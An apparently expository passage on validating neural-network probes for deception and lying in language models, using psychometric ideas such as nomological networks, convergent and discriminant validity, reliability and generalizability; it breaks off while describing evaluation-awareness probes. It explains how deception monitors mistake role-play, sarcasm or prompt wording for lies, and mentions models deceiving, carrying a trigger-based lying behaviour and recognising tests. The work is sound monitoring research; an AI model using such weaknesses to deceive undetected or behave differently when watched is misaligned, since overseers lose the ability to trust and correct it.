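# Construct validity for concepts defined by neural-network probes

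## What a probe reads and why its label needs validating

A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from a neural network's internal state. When a deception probe is run on a language model partway through an answer, it returns a number, and its builders take a high number to mean that the model is deceiving someone. Construct validity, an older idea from psychological testing, is the extent to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct, and they postulate it to explain the scores. Deception inside a model is also a construct, and anyone who uses a probe for it has to decide what to call the score.

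### Building a probe

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and carries each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, often several thousand numbers long. This vector is the activation at that layer and token. A probe turns an activation h into a score s, usually by a linear rule:

s = w · h + b

The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, sums the products, and adds a constant b. The weights form a vector w, which is a direction in the same space as the activations. Researchers use such directions both to read a concept and to change it.

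To find w, a researcher needs a contrast set, which is two groups of texts that differ in the concept. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, built one for deception with a recipe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They fed simple factual statements to Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, as though the model had written them. Each statement appeared once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". They left out the last five tokens, so that the activations covered "The blue whale is the..." but not the word that makes the sentence true or false. They fitted a logistic regression to the activations at layer 20 to predict which instruction preceded each statement. To score a new response, they averaged over its tokens.

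A cruder method often works about as well. It subtracts one group's average activation from the other's and uses this mean difference as the direction. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. If the deceptive group averages (3, 1) and the honest group averages (1, 1), the mean difference is (2, 0). A new activation of (2.5, 4) then scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 5, which is closer to the deceptive average's score of 6 than to the honest average's score of 2. The second number doesn't affect the score because the two groups have the same average for it.

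The usual measure of a probe's accuracy is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If two deceptive responses score 6 and 3 and two honest ones score 4 and 2, the deceptive response scores higher in three of the four deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Three other procedures supply evidence about what a direction stands for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, gives the standard formulas for the first two. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs (h + αv, where h is the activations, v the direction and α the strength) and observes how the output changes. Removal deletes the component of the activations along a direction w, giving h − (h·w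 / ‖w‖²)w, and also observes the output. The third procedure trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild activations from a few active units at a time. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of these units, called features, without labels for any concept.

### What accuracy leaves open

Natarajan and colleagues tested their honest-versus-deceptive probe on ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses. Its AUROC ranged from 0.984, on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, to 0.374, on a benchmark that pressures the model to contradict facts it knows. The latter is worse than guessing, because the probe gave honest responses higher deception scores than deceptive ones more often than not. The probe also gave high scores to harmless fiction. In one case, the model truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX while playing a Boeing spokesperson, and the probe scored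 the answer as deceptive.

Better training data may raise a probe's score without showing that its label is correct. When the same researchers trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. But near-perfect scores like these are easy to get, because each probe had only to find something that separated the two groups in its own dataset. That may not have been the same thing in all ten datasets, and it may not have been deception in any of them.

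In the instruction pairs, for example, the two groups differ in the word "deceptive", but also in the kind of character the model has to play and perhaps in what it is about to assert. Any of these differences would let a probe succeed. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a contrast set of 306 pairs in which every statement is true, so one of its "dishonest" examples is the sentence that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The label records that the instruction was deceptive, even though nobody lied. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that such a label need not match whether the model lied. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that their probes pick up the intent to deceive, since the words of the response are the same in both groups. Their design rules out the content of the statement as an explanation, but not role-play or a bare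 trace of the instruction.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) identifies three attributes that can be confounded with truth in datasets of true and false statements: how likely the statement is as text, whether the model's adopted persona would believe it, and whether saying it follows the instructions.

Attributes like these are rivals to the intended concept because they could also explain a probe's scores. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of the original deception probes against a set of rivals. They wrote prompts that led a model to produce false statements without trying to deceive anyone: sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", an actor reciting a character's excuse. Both probes wrongly flagged these honest statements 87% to 100% of the time. They flagged translations and paraphrases of deceptive lines less than 36% of the time. In another case,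 a medieval peasant says what a medieval peasant would believe. The probe trained on role-play scenarios flagged 96% of the peasant's statements, while the probe trained on instruction pairs flagged 4%, although both were called deception probes. The result covers two probes on one model, and other designs may do better, but it shows that a probe's accuracy is not enough to justify its label.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, proves that the step from decodability to validity does not hold in general. Let T be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and let N do the same for a rival concept. One score is T alone, and the other is T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. If α = 0.5, the second score is 0 or 0.5 for inputs without the concept and 1 or 1.5 for inputs with it. Every positive case still outranks every negative one, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. Yet if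 N changes while T stays fixed, the first score stays the same and the second changes by 0.5. A larger test set with labels for T would not reveal this difference, because both scores already separate the positive and negative cases perfectly. The difference shows only if someone thinks of N and varies it.

### No accepted criterion

One could validate a deception probe by checking it against a collection of responses that everyone agrees are deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that no such collection exists for strategic deception, the kind that worries safety researchers. They define it as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. Labeling a response as strategically deceptive therefore requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve,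 and they identify three places where this knowledge is lacking.

A model may deceive by reflex. One trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice will mislead Alice, but probably without a plan about what she will believe. A model may also be writing fiction. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was cast as a secret service agent who hides a breach from the President, it replied with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, which suggests it was telling a story more than lying. Or a prompt may change what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying so under most questioning. Smith and colleagues think its belief about its own identity may have changed, in which case its answers were honest.

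Labeling responses from the model's written reasoning avoids some of these doubts when that reasoning includes a stated intention to deceive. But it labels deception as honest whenever the reasoning doesn't mention it, which is when a probe would be most useful.

### Four kinds of validation

Psychologists faced the same difficulty in the early 1950s. A committee of the American Psychological Association was drafting standards for published tests, but personality tests did not fit these standards well because no one could check an anxiety score against a person's true level of anxiety. Two of the committee's members, Cronbach and Meehl, set out a solution in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which became the classic paper on the subject. It distinguishes four kinds of validation by the role a criterion plays in each.

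To establish predictive validity, the investigator gives the test and correlates the scores with a later outcome. An employer who doesn't care whether applicants can manipulate blocks will still use a block test if it predicts something about their work. Concurrent validity is established the same way, except that the criterion, such as a psychiatric diagnosis, is available at about the time of the test. For content validity, the investigator defines a universe of tasks and systematically samples the test from it. No outside outcome is needed, because the test is itself a sample of what is being measured.

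The instruction-pair probe's AUROC is evidence of concurrent validity, with the instruction as the criterion. A probe that predicted false reports several steps ahead would have predictive validity for those reports. Content validity would require test cases drawn from an agreed set of deceptive situations, and the disputes over role-play and reflex show that no such set exists.

Construct validation, the fourth kind, becomes necessary when nobody accepts a criterion or a universe of content as fully adequate to define the attribute. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an investigator who checks a test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. Asked about one patient, the psychiatrist admits that the man was easy-going but had straightened a desk blotter, and that this influenced the rating. Straightening a blotter is no better a sample of rigidity than the test items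 were, so it is arbitrary to treat either measure as the standard for the other. Checking a probe against an instruction label, or against another model's verdict on whether a response is deceptive, is much like checking the test against the psychiatrist's ratings.

Researchers could avoid having to validate a probe's label by defining the concept as whatever the procedure measures, as operationalists do, but they could then say much less about new situations. They could also put off validation until they have a perfect criterion, but the history of the thermometer suggests that they don't need one. People first trusted mercury thermometers because the mercury rose when things felt hotter. They then found that observers agreed more about the mercury than about the feeling, and that melting points measured this way were more regular. The kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why, and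 people no longer correct thermometers by touch. A rough criterion can therefore be enough to develop an instrument that people later trust more than the criterion itself. A contrast set with doubtful labels might do the same for a probe, provided that other evidence supports the probe.

### The nomological network

That other evidence needs a structure. Cronbach and Meehl call it a nomological network, after the Greek word for law, and they give six principles for it. In plain words:

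1. To say scientifically what something is, one states the laws in which it occurs. The interlocking set of these laws is the network.
2. A law in the network may link observable things to each other, a construct to something observable, or one construct to another. It may hold strictly or only as a statistical tendency.
3. A construct is admissible only if its network touches observation somewhere. The chain from construct to observation may be long.
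4. Learning more about a construct means adding laws to its network or making the existing ones more definite. A young construct has few.
5. A new construct or relation earns its place if it yields predictions that observation confirms, or if fewer laws then suffice for the same predictions. When an observation does not fit, the scientist has some freedom in choosing which part to revise.
6. Two very different operations measure the same thing if their positions in the network tie them to the same construct. How confident one can be depends on the support for that part of the network, and nobody has to compare the two operations directly.

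The sixth matters most for probes. Physicists speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in the laboratory, although no single instrument measures both, because one body of theory connects the two. Reading activations, steering a model and asking it questions are also very different operations. If all three are to count as measures of deception, someone has to state the laws that tie each of them to deception, and those laws must have passed some tests. A correlation between two scores is not enough, because two probes built from the same contrast set will tend to agree whatever that set actually marks.

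Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the nomological network with two later accounts of validity. Messick and Kane ask whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of a score. Borsboom's account is more demanding because it requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause the differences in the scores. Freiesleben prefers the nomological network for language models because it gives a construct a definite meaning without first settling what it would be for a model to possess, say, reasoning. That argument concerns benchmarks, which record only a model's answers. A probe reads the model's internals, where experimenters can partly test a causal claim through steering and removal, so Borsboom's requirement is easier to address. Even so, they need to know what deception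 should cause before the result of an intervention can count for or against such a claim, and the nomological network is where they write that down.

### Test X

Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the method with an imaginary test. Scores on test X correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. It does need interpretation if someone claims that test X measures proneness to anxiety. The test might instead measure academic aspiration, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news, and the correlation is consistent with both explanations.

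Further findings separate the two interpretations.

| Compared with test X | Correlation | If X measures anxiety proneness | If X measures academic aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweating at news of a failed exam | .50 | expected | expected |
| Fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness | .45 | expected | no clear reason for it |
| Loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shock | .55 | expected | no clear reason for it |
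| Taylor Anxiety scale, an existing questionnaire | .68 | expected | no clear reason for it |
| Social class, vocational aim, value-orientation | negligible | none expected | some correlation expected |

Average scores on Test X also fall in a sensible order across four diagnosed groups, from patients with an anxiety state through reactive depression and normal subjects to psychopathic personalities. Sweating under threat of failure in psychology correlates .60 with sweating under threat of failure in mathematics. This correlation doesn't involve Test X, but it supports a different part of the network, the assumption that the sweating reflects something more general than feelings about one course.

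The last row of the table rules out the rival interpretation that X measures academic aspiration. If X did measure aspiration, people with high and low scores should differ in their career aims and values, and probably in social class. They do not, so Cronbach and Meehl think it "fairly safe" to reject the rival interpretation. This inference depends on a small network of claims about aspiration itself, and someone who denied that ambitious students have distinctive career aims could still defend the rival interpretation. The positive correlations alone could not have ruled it out, however many there were, because a score that mixed anxiety with aspiration might have produced all of them.

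Campbell and Fiske named the two kinds of evidence in 1959 and introduced a matrix for displaying them. Convergent validity is agreement among different ways of measuring the same construct, as between test X, the Taylor scale and the fraternity brothers. Discriminant validity is a measure's separation from measures of other constructs, as between test X and social class. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), on measurement in economics, says the network implies both in advance: what the construct should go along with and what it should be distinct from. Klein's requirement for separation is that a score should not depend on the other construct once the target is held fixed. The measures can still be correlated, since some constructs really do go together.

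The instruction-pair probe meets part of this standard because it can tell one instruction from another. But a measure of deception should also stay low on sarcasm and recitation, and Gupta and colleagues found false alarm rates of 87% and above in those cases.

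## Writing down the concept, its predicted relations and its rivals

Someone who defines a concept after seeing a probe's results can nearly always make it fit them. If a lie probe flags sarcasm, its builder can decide that sarcasm is a kind of lie. Freiesleben therefore recommends designing the nomological network before the test. Cronbach and Meehl say the network must also be explicit enough for other people to accept or reject it. In their example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault, while another includes repressed hostility. The same evidence may convince the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't.

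Lying is a convenient concept to practice on because it has a short definition and researchers have already found several attributes that a lie probe might detect instead.

### Fixing the definition

Some researchers who study lie probes follow the philosopher Don Fallis in saying that an AI lies if it states something it believes to be false. Lying in this sense differs from strategic deception. A model can deceive someone without lying, by stating a misleading truth, and it can lie without any further aim.

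The word "believes" is still ambiguous, since a model can play a character whose views contradict its usual answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* measures lying against the default belief, the position that the model's ordinary assistant persona takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. To find it, the researchers sampled five answers to each question under a plain assistant prompt and discarded the questions the assistant got wrong. An answer that contradicts the default belief counts as a lie even if it suits the character, on the grounds that the user receives the same falsehood either way.

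This choice of definition can change whether a probe passes or fails. Gupta and colleagues counted a probe's flags on the medieval peasant's statements as false alarms. If the statements were measured against the default belief instead, many of those flags would be correct detections, and the probe that flagged almost none of the statements would fail. Either definition is defensible, but a researcher who picks one after seeing the scores can make either probe look valid.

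### Predictions, rivals and stopping points

The next step is to list what the lie score should rise with and what it should not depend on, and to give each relation a rough size, which existing results can help set. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, most of the earlier probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* separated true answers from a character's false ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But the true answers always followed the plain assistant prompt and the false ones the character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. When both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt, only two of the earlier probes stayed above 0.85. An AUROC of 0.85 under a shared prompt is therefore a demanding but reachable minimum.

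The list should also include kinds of lie that the contrast set lacks. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes probes trained on instructed lies about simple facts and then tested on other kinds of lie. In one setting, a model denies knowing the answer to a question because the user has stated a harmful intention. In another, it picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions.

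Four rivals should each have a row. Three are the confounds from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*: likelihood, instruction compliance and persona belief. The first two tend to accompany honesty because training makes honest answers more probable and teaches models to be honest, so a lie is often improbable text and breaks a rule. *The Truth Was Never Gone* adds the prescribed answer, which is the answer the task calls for. It matches the true answer whenever the model is supposed to be truthful but, unlike compliance, doesn't depend on what the model actually answered.

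A network for a lie probe, with lying measured against the default belief, might look like this:

| Compared with the probe's score | Role | Predicted relation | Result that would end the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies and truthful answers to the same questions, under the same prompt | observable | lies score higher, AUROC at least 0.85 | AUROC near 0.5 |
| Kinds of lie missing from the contrast set | observable | lies score higher, AUROC at least 0.75 for each kind | AUROC near 0.5 for most kinds |
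| Rewordings of the same statement | observable | correlation of at least 0.8 between versions | rewording often reverses the verdict |
| Honest mistakes, against correct answers | neighboring construct (falsity) | little difference, AUROC between 0.4 and 0.6 | mistakes score as high as lies |
| Intent to deceive | neighboring construct | positive correlation, 0.3 to 0.7 | no relation to lying once intent is held fixed |
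| Likelihood of the answer as text | rival | between −0.2 and 0.2 once lying is held fixed | improbable truths outscore probable lies |
| Instruction compliance | rival | between −0.2 and 0.2 once lying is held fixed | disobedient truths outscore obedient lies |
| Persona belief | rival | between −0.2 and 0.2 once lying is held fixed | truths the character rejects outscore lies it accepts |
| Prescribed answer | rival | between −0.2 and 0.2 once lying is held fixed | truths outscore lies where the task calls for a lie |

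The numbers are working guesses, and another researcher could reasonably move them. What matters is that they exist before the data do.

Some of the rows need data that researchers don't usually collect. A model that believes a falsehood is not lying when it repeats it, so honest mistakes should score low on a probe for lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* cannot test this, because its researchers discarded every question that the assistant got wrong. Every false answer in the remaining data is also a lie, so a probe for falsity would do as well as a probe for lying.

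The list of rivals is never complete. Klein asks anyone who claims that a direction measures a concept to name the plausible rivals and report a test for each. Klein treats passing those tests as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

### Floors and ceilings

Economists face a similar problem when they measure something like policy uncertainty from newspaper text. In a 2026 lecture, Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Construct Validity*, turned the nomological network into a set of inequalities. Let m be a candidate measure, such as a probe's score, and let Q be whatever the researcher holds fixed. Then:

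- for each related quantity Z, corr(m, Z | Q) ≥ c
- for each distinct quantity W, |corr(m, W | Q)| ≤ d
- for two groups that should differ, (mean of m in group 1 − mean of m in group 0) / σ ≥ δ, where σ is the standard deviation of m

The floor c expresses convergent validity and the ceiling d expresses discriminant validity. The gap δ, like the AUROC in the table, expresses how well the scores separate the two groups. If the groups are the same size and their scores follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.85 corresponds to a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations.

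The choice of Q matters most for the ceilings. Suppose lies and truthful answers are equally common, and 90% of lies but only 10% of truthful answers disobey an instruction. A perfect probe, scoring 1 for every lie and 0 for every truthful answer, would correlate 0.8 with disobedience, so a ceiling of 0.2 on the overall correlation would reject it. The ceiling has to apply separately among lies and among truthful answers, where a good probe's score should not vary with disobedience.

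Dell and Rambachan call the set of measures that satisfy every inequality the admissible set. They recommend reporting each measure's slack, the distance by which it clears or misses each threshold. Suppose the thresholds are a gap of at least 1.2, a correlation with intent of at least 0.3, and a ceiling of 0.2 for compliance. Probe A has values of 1.6, 0.5 and 0.45, so its slacks are +0.4, +0.2 and −0.25, and it is excluded. Probe B has values of 1.3, 0.4 and 0.15, so its slacks are +0.1, +0.1 and +0.05, and it is admissible. A researcher choosing by accuracy would have picked A. B passes only narrowly, and a ceiling of 0.1 would have excluded it too.

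If no probe survives, no candidate has been shown to measure the concept. If several survive, any conclusion drawn from them becomes a range. For example, if one surviving probe classifies 2% of a model's answers as lies and another classifies 6% as lies, the data support an estimate of between 2% and 6%, before allowing for sampling error.

This scheme depends on well-chosen thresholds and comparison measures. Dell and Rambachan want thresholds to come from earlier evidence, benchmarks, expert judgment or knowledge of the subject. They want at least some of the comparison measures to be well accepted and to come from a different method. They prefer a few well-measured restrictions to a dense network of poorly justified ones. They also warn that when measurement is easy, people may search through many candidates for one that gives the desired answer. Probes take very little compute to train,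 which is a good reason to fix both the thresholds and the list of candidates in advance.

### Four standards for belief

The definition of lying depends on belief, so the nomological network must include an account of what a belief inside a model would do. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a representation is belief-like to the degree that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A probe for such a representation becomes a lie probe when it is run on the model's own statements, because a low score then means that the model has stated something it represents as false.

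Accuracy requires the probe to be right about facts that the model should know. This rules out few rival concepts, because researchers can only test it on uncontroversial facts, and for those facts truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann showed this danger with probes that Azaria and Mitchell had built from statements without negations. After they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences.

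Coherence requires a probe to give rewordings the same score, to give a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to 1, and to work on compound sentences. Testing this requires no labels. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" must still sum to 1. Coherence rules out probes that react to wording, but not a probe for what most Westerners believe. A probe that returned 0.5 for every statement would also pass the negation test.

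Uniformity requires one method of reading beliefs to work across subjects. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against it, since the direction for truth seemed to differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because a model might track truth in a piecemeal way that a single direction cannot capture. A failure is therefore stronger evidence against the probe than against the model having the belief. A lie probe that fails may need a narrower name, such as a probe for instructed lies about simple facts.

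The use standard requires the model to rely on the representation, as it would on a belief, when it produces its output. For example, if a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain, but recommends a newspaper after an experimenter shifts its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity, that is evidence of use. This standard is the most constraining and the hardest to apply, because what a model does also depends on what it is trying to do. An honest model and a deceitful one both benefit from true beliefs but will give different answers. Use is easier to test for grammar, where the expected effect doesn't depend on the model's aims. If an experimenter edits the representation of "People" from plural to singular, "is" should become more likely than "are" as the next word.

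The four standards set minimum requirements for a belief probe, but none of them rules out a rival concept. A probe for common opinion could meet the first three, and it could meet the fourth wherever a model does well by repeating what most people think. To exclude this rival, the researcher has to add cases where most people are wrong and the model has the correct information. The standards are a good start on the predicted relations for belief, but the researcher has to find the rival concepts elsewhere.

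### Correlated across what?

A correlation is always computed across a set of units. In psychology the units are usually people, so a correlation might be that people who score high on test X also tend to sweat more. In the lie-detection work that *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* describes, the unit is a transcript, consisting of one question and one model's reply. In Freiesleben's proposal for benchmarks, the unit is the model, and the question is whether models that do well at reasoning also do well at working memory.

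Probe scores can rise with lying within each model but fall with it across models. Suppose truthful answers score 1 and lies score 2 in model A, and half its answers are lies. In model B, truthful answers score 4 and lies score 5, and a tenth of its answers are lies. The probe separates lies from truths perfectly within each model, but the average score is 1.5 for A and 4.1 for B, so the model that lies less has the higher average. This can happen because each model has its own activations and usually its own probe, so the two sets of scores are not on a common scale.

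Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) show in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* how much the choice of units can matter. They gave 14 models the questionnaire answers of 272 Taiwanese students and asked the models to predict each student's answers on other questionnaires. They compared the models on two quantities: how closely a model's internal directions for traits matched the pattern of human correlations, and how large the trait correlations in its answers were relative to the human ones. The two quantities correlated 0.68 across all 14 models, 0.90 among the seven with instruction tuning (training that teaches a model to follow requests), and 0.17 among the seven without it. The figure of 0.68 describes neither group well, although the difference between the groups is not conclusive with so few models.

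It is also unclear what a model corresponds to in a human study. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary or a population from which each prompt samples a member. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, says it is neither and warns against analyzing 1,000 replies from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants.

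The closest precedent in human testing for a contrast set is a method that Cronbach and Meehl recommend when differences between people are hard to measure without the test itself. The experimenter changes a state within the same person, for instance by giving them one task that matters to them and one that doesn't, and checks whether their test score changes. A probe study does the same by varying the inputs to one model. Its results can support a claim that the probe's score tracks lying in that model, but a claim about which models lie more needs its own row in the nomological network and its own data.

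### Borrowing a network from human psychology

Decades of research on humans have produced networks of predicted relations for many of the concepts that people want to probe, such as anxiety or well-being. *ALIGNS* (Larsen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) offers three ready-made networks with more than 550,000 indicators. The evidence is mixed on whether such networks hold inside a language model.

Sühr and colleagues found that models often agree with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". They measured this bias on a five-point scale by reversing the scores of the opposite items and comparing the averages. The difference is 0 for a consistent respondent and 4 for one who always agrees. People averaged close to 0 in a sample of about a million, while GPT-4 scored 0.6 and both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. The five personality factors that appear in human answers did not appear clearly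 in any model's answers.

Relations can also reverse. Lin describes simulations of Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter orders participants to give electric shocks. Models prompted to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models with no personality prompt. The sign of a relation may also depend on the instrument. In *Don't Ask* (2026), the average correlation between pairs of concepts was 0.23 when models rated themselves in numbers, but −0.10 and 0.02 in two sets of probe readings for the same concepts.

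Other relations between traits found in humans do hold in models. Lin cites work in which agreeableness had the expected strong negative relation to manipulative and callous traits when models chose between detailed scenarios instead of rating themselves. Lin suspects that some of the failures come from unsuitable instruments rather than the absence of the construct.

Hsu and colleagues made the comparison inside the models. For each of 16 traits, they computed a direction as the mean difference in activations between prompts describing a person with the highest possible answers for that trait and prompts describing one with the lowest, with all other answers random. They then checked whether traits with similar directions were also correlated in the students. The match was 0.66 in the largest instruction-tuned model and at most 0.14 in any model without such tuning. In their answers, the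 larger models exaggerated the human correlations by 19% to 39% after a correction for measurement error. This suggests using human data to predict the signs and order of the relations, but not their sizes. The models were also imitating students, so their directions may reflect what they have learned about people and need not describe any traits of their own.

The network of predicted relations could instead come from the model. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) recovers relations among moral concepts by comparing the weight vectors of separately trained probes. But a network taken entirely from probes cannot be an independent check on those probes.

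Freiesleben argues for starting with the human network anyway, because it is the most mature theory available and keeps the technical meaning of a word close to what readers will understand by it. If "anxiety" in a model had none of the relations that anxiety has in people, the word would mislead almost everyone. Sühr and colleagues are more skeptical, since a network for language models might share nothing with the human one. As a compromise, Lin suggests looking for computational analogs, which keep a construct's role in a theory without assuming the human mechanism. For lying, this would mean keeping the conflict between statement and belief and dropping bodily signs of stress.

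The human network is therefore best treated as a first draft, with each row marked as coming from the definition or from human data. If a row from the definition fails, for example because lies don't score higher than truthful answers under the same prompt, the probe does not measure lying as defined. If a row from human personality research fails, that relation may not hold in models. The researcher can then revise the network, but Cronbach and Meehl require the revised version to pass a test on fresh data.

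## Measuring how far probes for one concept agree

If several probes measure the same construct, their scores should agree. This agreement is the easiest evidence of convergent validity to obtain, because a researcher can check it without a set of statements that everyone agrees are lies. However, two good probes may disagree because both are noisy. Agreement may also arise because one person wrote the prompts for both probes, even if neither measures the construct well.

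### How noise hides agreement

Reliability is the share of variance in a score that persists when incidental measurement choices change. Suppose a researcher builds a lie probe, builds a second one from a reworded honesty instruction, and scores the same 500 responses with both. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.6, about 60% of the variance in each set is common to both, and the other 40% is specific to that set's wording.

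Low reliability weakens every correlation that a score has with anything else. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much over a century ago, and *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the formula:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

Here r(true) is the correlation between the two scores without their noise. Two probes that measure exactly the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.5, would correlate at only 0.5. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities undoes this reduction, which psychologists call the correction for attenuation. Suppose two lie probes correlate at 0.42 and have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. The square root of 0.6 × 0.7 is about 0.65, so the corrected correlation is 0.42 / 0.65, or about 0.65. The stable parts of the two scores share about 42% of their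 variance (0.65 squared), compared with 18% for the raw scores (0.42 squared).

Psychologists use several tasks to measure the ability to inhibit a wrong response. In the Stroop task, people name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. In the flanker task, they respond to a symbol surrounded by distracting ones. Published correlations between the two tasks run from −0.05 to 0.23, and some researchers have concluded that inhibition is several abilities. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, examined 24 such tasks and found that the noise from trial to trial was about eight times as large as the true differences among people. In a simulated example with realistic noise, a true correlation of 0.78 appeared as 0.33. The low published correlations are therefore not enough to tell whether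 inhibition is one ability or several.

Correlations corrected for unreliability can still be far from the true value. When Rouder and colleagues simulated studies with a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% of them were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. A corrected value needs an interval, which may be too wide to be useful when reliabilities are low.

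They also point out that adding participants makes an observed correlation more precise but no less biased, and that only more trials per person reduce the bias. For probes, responses take the place of participants, so scoring 50,000 responses instead of 500 gives a more precise estimate of a correlation that is still too low. To reduce the bias, the researcher has to improve the probes themselves, for example by averaging over several wordings or training on more examples. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), directions built from the same type of prompt with 5 to 30 training examples varied so widely that the variation obscured the differences between prompt types. With 200 to 500 examples, repeated versions were nearly identical.

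Even when reliability is high, the correction can mislead if the errors in the two scores are not independent. Two probes that share a prompt also share some of that prompt's peculiarities, which raise the observed correlation, and the correction then inflates it further. The result also depends on which incidental choices the researcher varied when estimating reliability. If the researcher in the example had kept the wording fixed and changed only the training facts, the reliabilities might have been 0.98, and the corrected correlation would have been 0.43 instead of 0.65. The lower figure applies to two particular probes, while the higher one estimates how well the two kinds of probe would agree if each were averaged over many wordings.

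### Separating the sources of noise

A probe's score depends on many choices, including the wording of the prompts, the test items and the layer. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, estimates how much variance each choice contributes. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) explains the theory for researchers who measure brain waves and heart rate. The things a researcher wants to compare are called the objects of measurement, and each kind of choice that could have been made differently is called a facet. An object's universe score is its average score over all the choices the researcher counts as acceptable, and reliability is always relative to that set of choices.

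The analysis has two steps. First the researcher varies the facets and estimates how much variance each one produces, alone and in combination. Then the researcher uses those estimates to work out how many prompts or items a reliable measurement would need. For a comparison of models that uses k framings of a prompt and n sets of test items, the generalizability coefficient is:

Eρ² = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mf)/k + σ²(mi)/n + σ²(res)/(kn)]

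- σ²(m) is the variance among the models' universe scores, which is the signal.
- σ²(mf) is the variance from models responding differently to different framings. It is large if one framing ranks model A above model B and another reverses them.
- σ²(mi) is the same thing for test items.
- σ²(res) is everything left over, including cases where a model responds unusually to one framing on one set of items.

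Suppose the four variances are 1, 4, 1 and 4. With one framing and one set of items, the coefficient is 1/(1 + 4 + 1 + 4) = 0.1. Unlimited items would remove the last two terms and raise it only to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, but unlimited framings would remove the second and fourth terms and raise it to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

A framing that raises every model's score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, so the formula doesn't count it as error. Reporting the level of a score, not just a ranking, requires a stricter coefficient, Φ, which counts such shifts as error.

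Rocha and colleagues warn about hidden facets. A facet is hidden when a study uses only one condition of it, so researchers can't estimate its variance and will probably overestimate the study's reliability. A probe built from one pair of prompts has a hidden facet because the prompts never vary.

### One concept in 36 framings

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, drew attention to this facet for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by taking the difference between mean activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that read like ordinary use. They then report how well this direction separates other test prompts from ordinary ones, and some have asked whether the score rises with model size. But the method does not specify how a prompt should announce an evaluation.

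Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings. One evaluation framing describes a trial in which human overseers watch for bad conduct. One deployment framing places the model midway through a job for a user, and another describes a private chat that nobody will record or review. Noël paired each evaluation framing with each deployment framing, giving 36 pairs. The task text inside the framings was byte-for-byte identical, so only the framing could produce a difference between directions. For each model, the score was the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, on 400 prompts labeled as testing or deployment.

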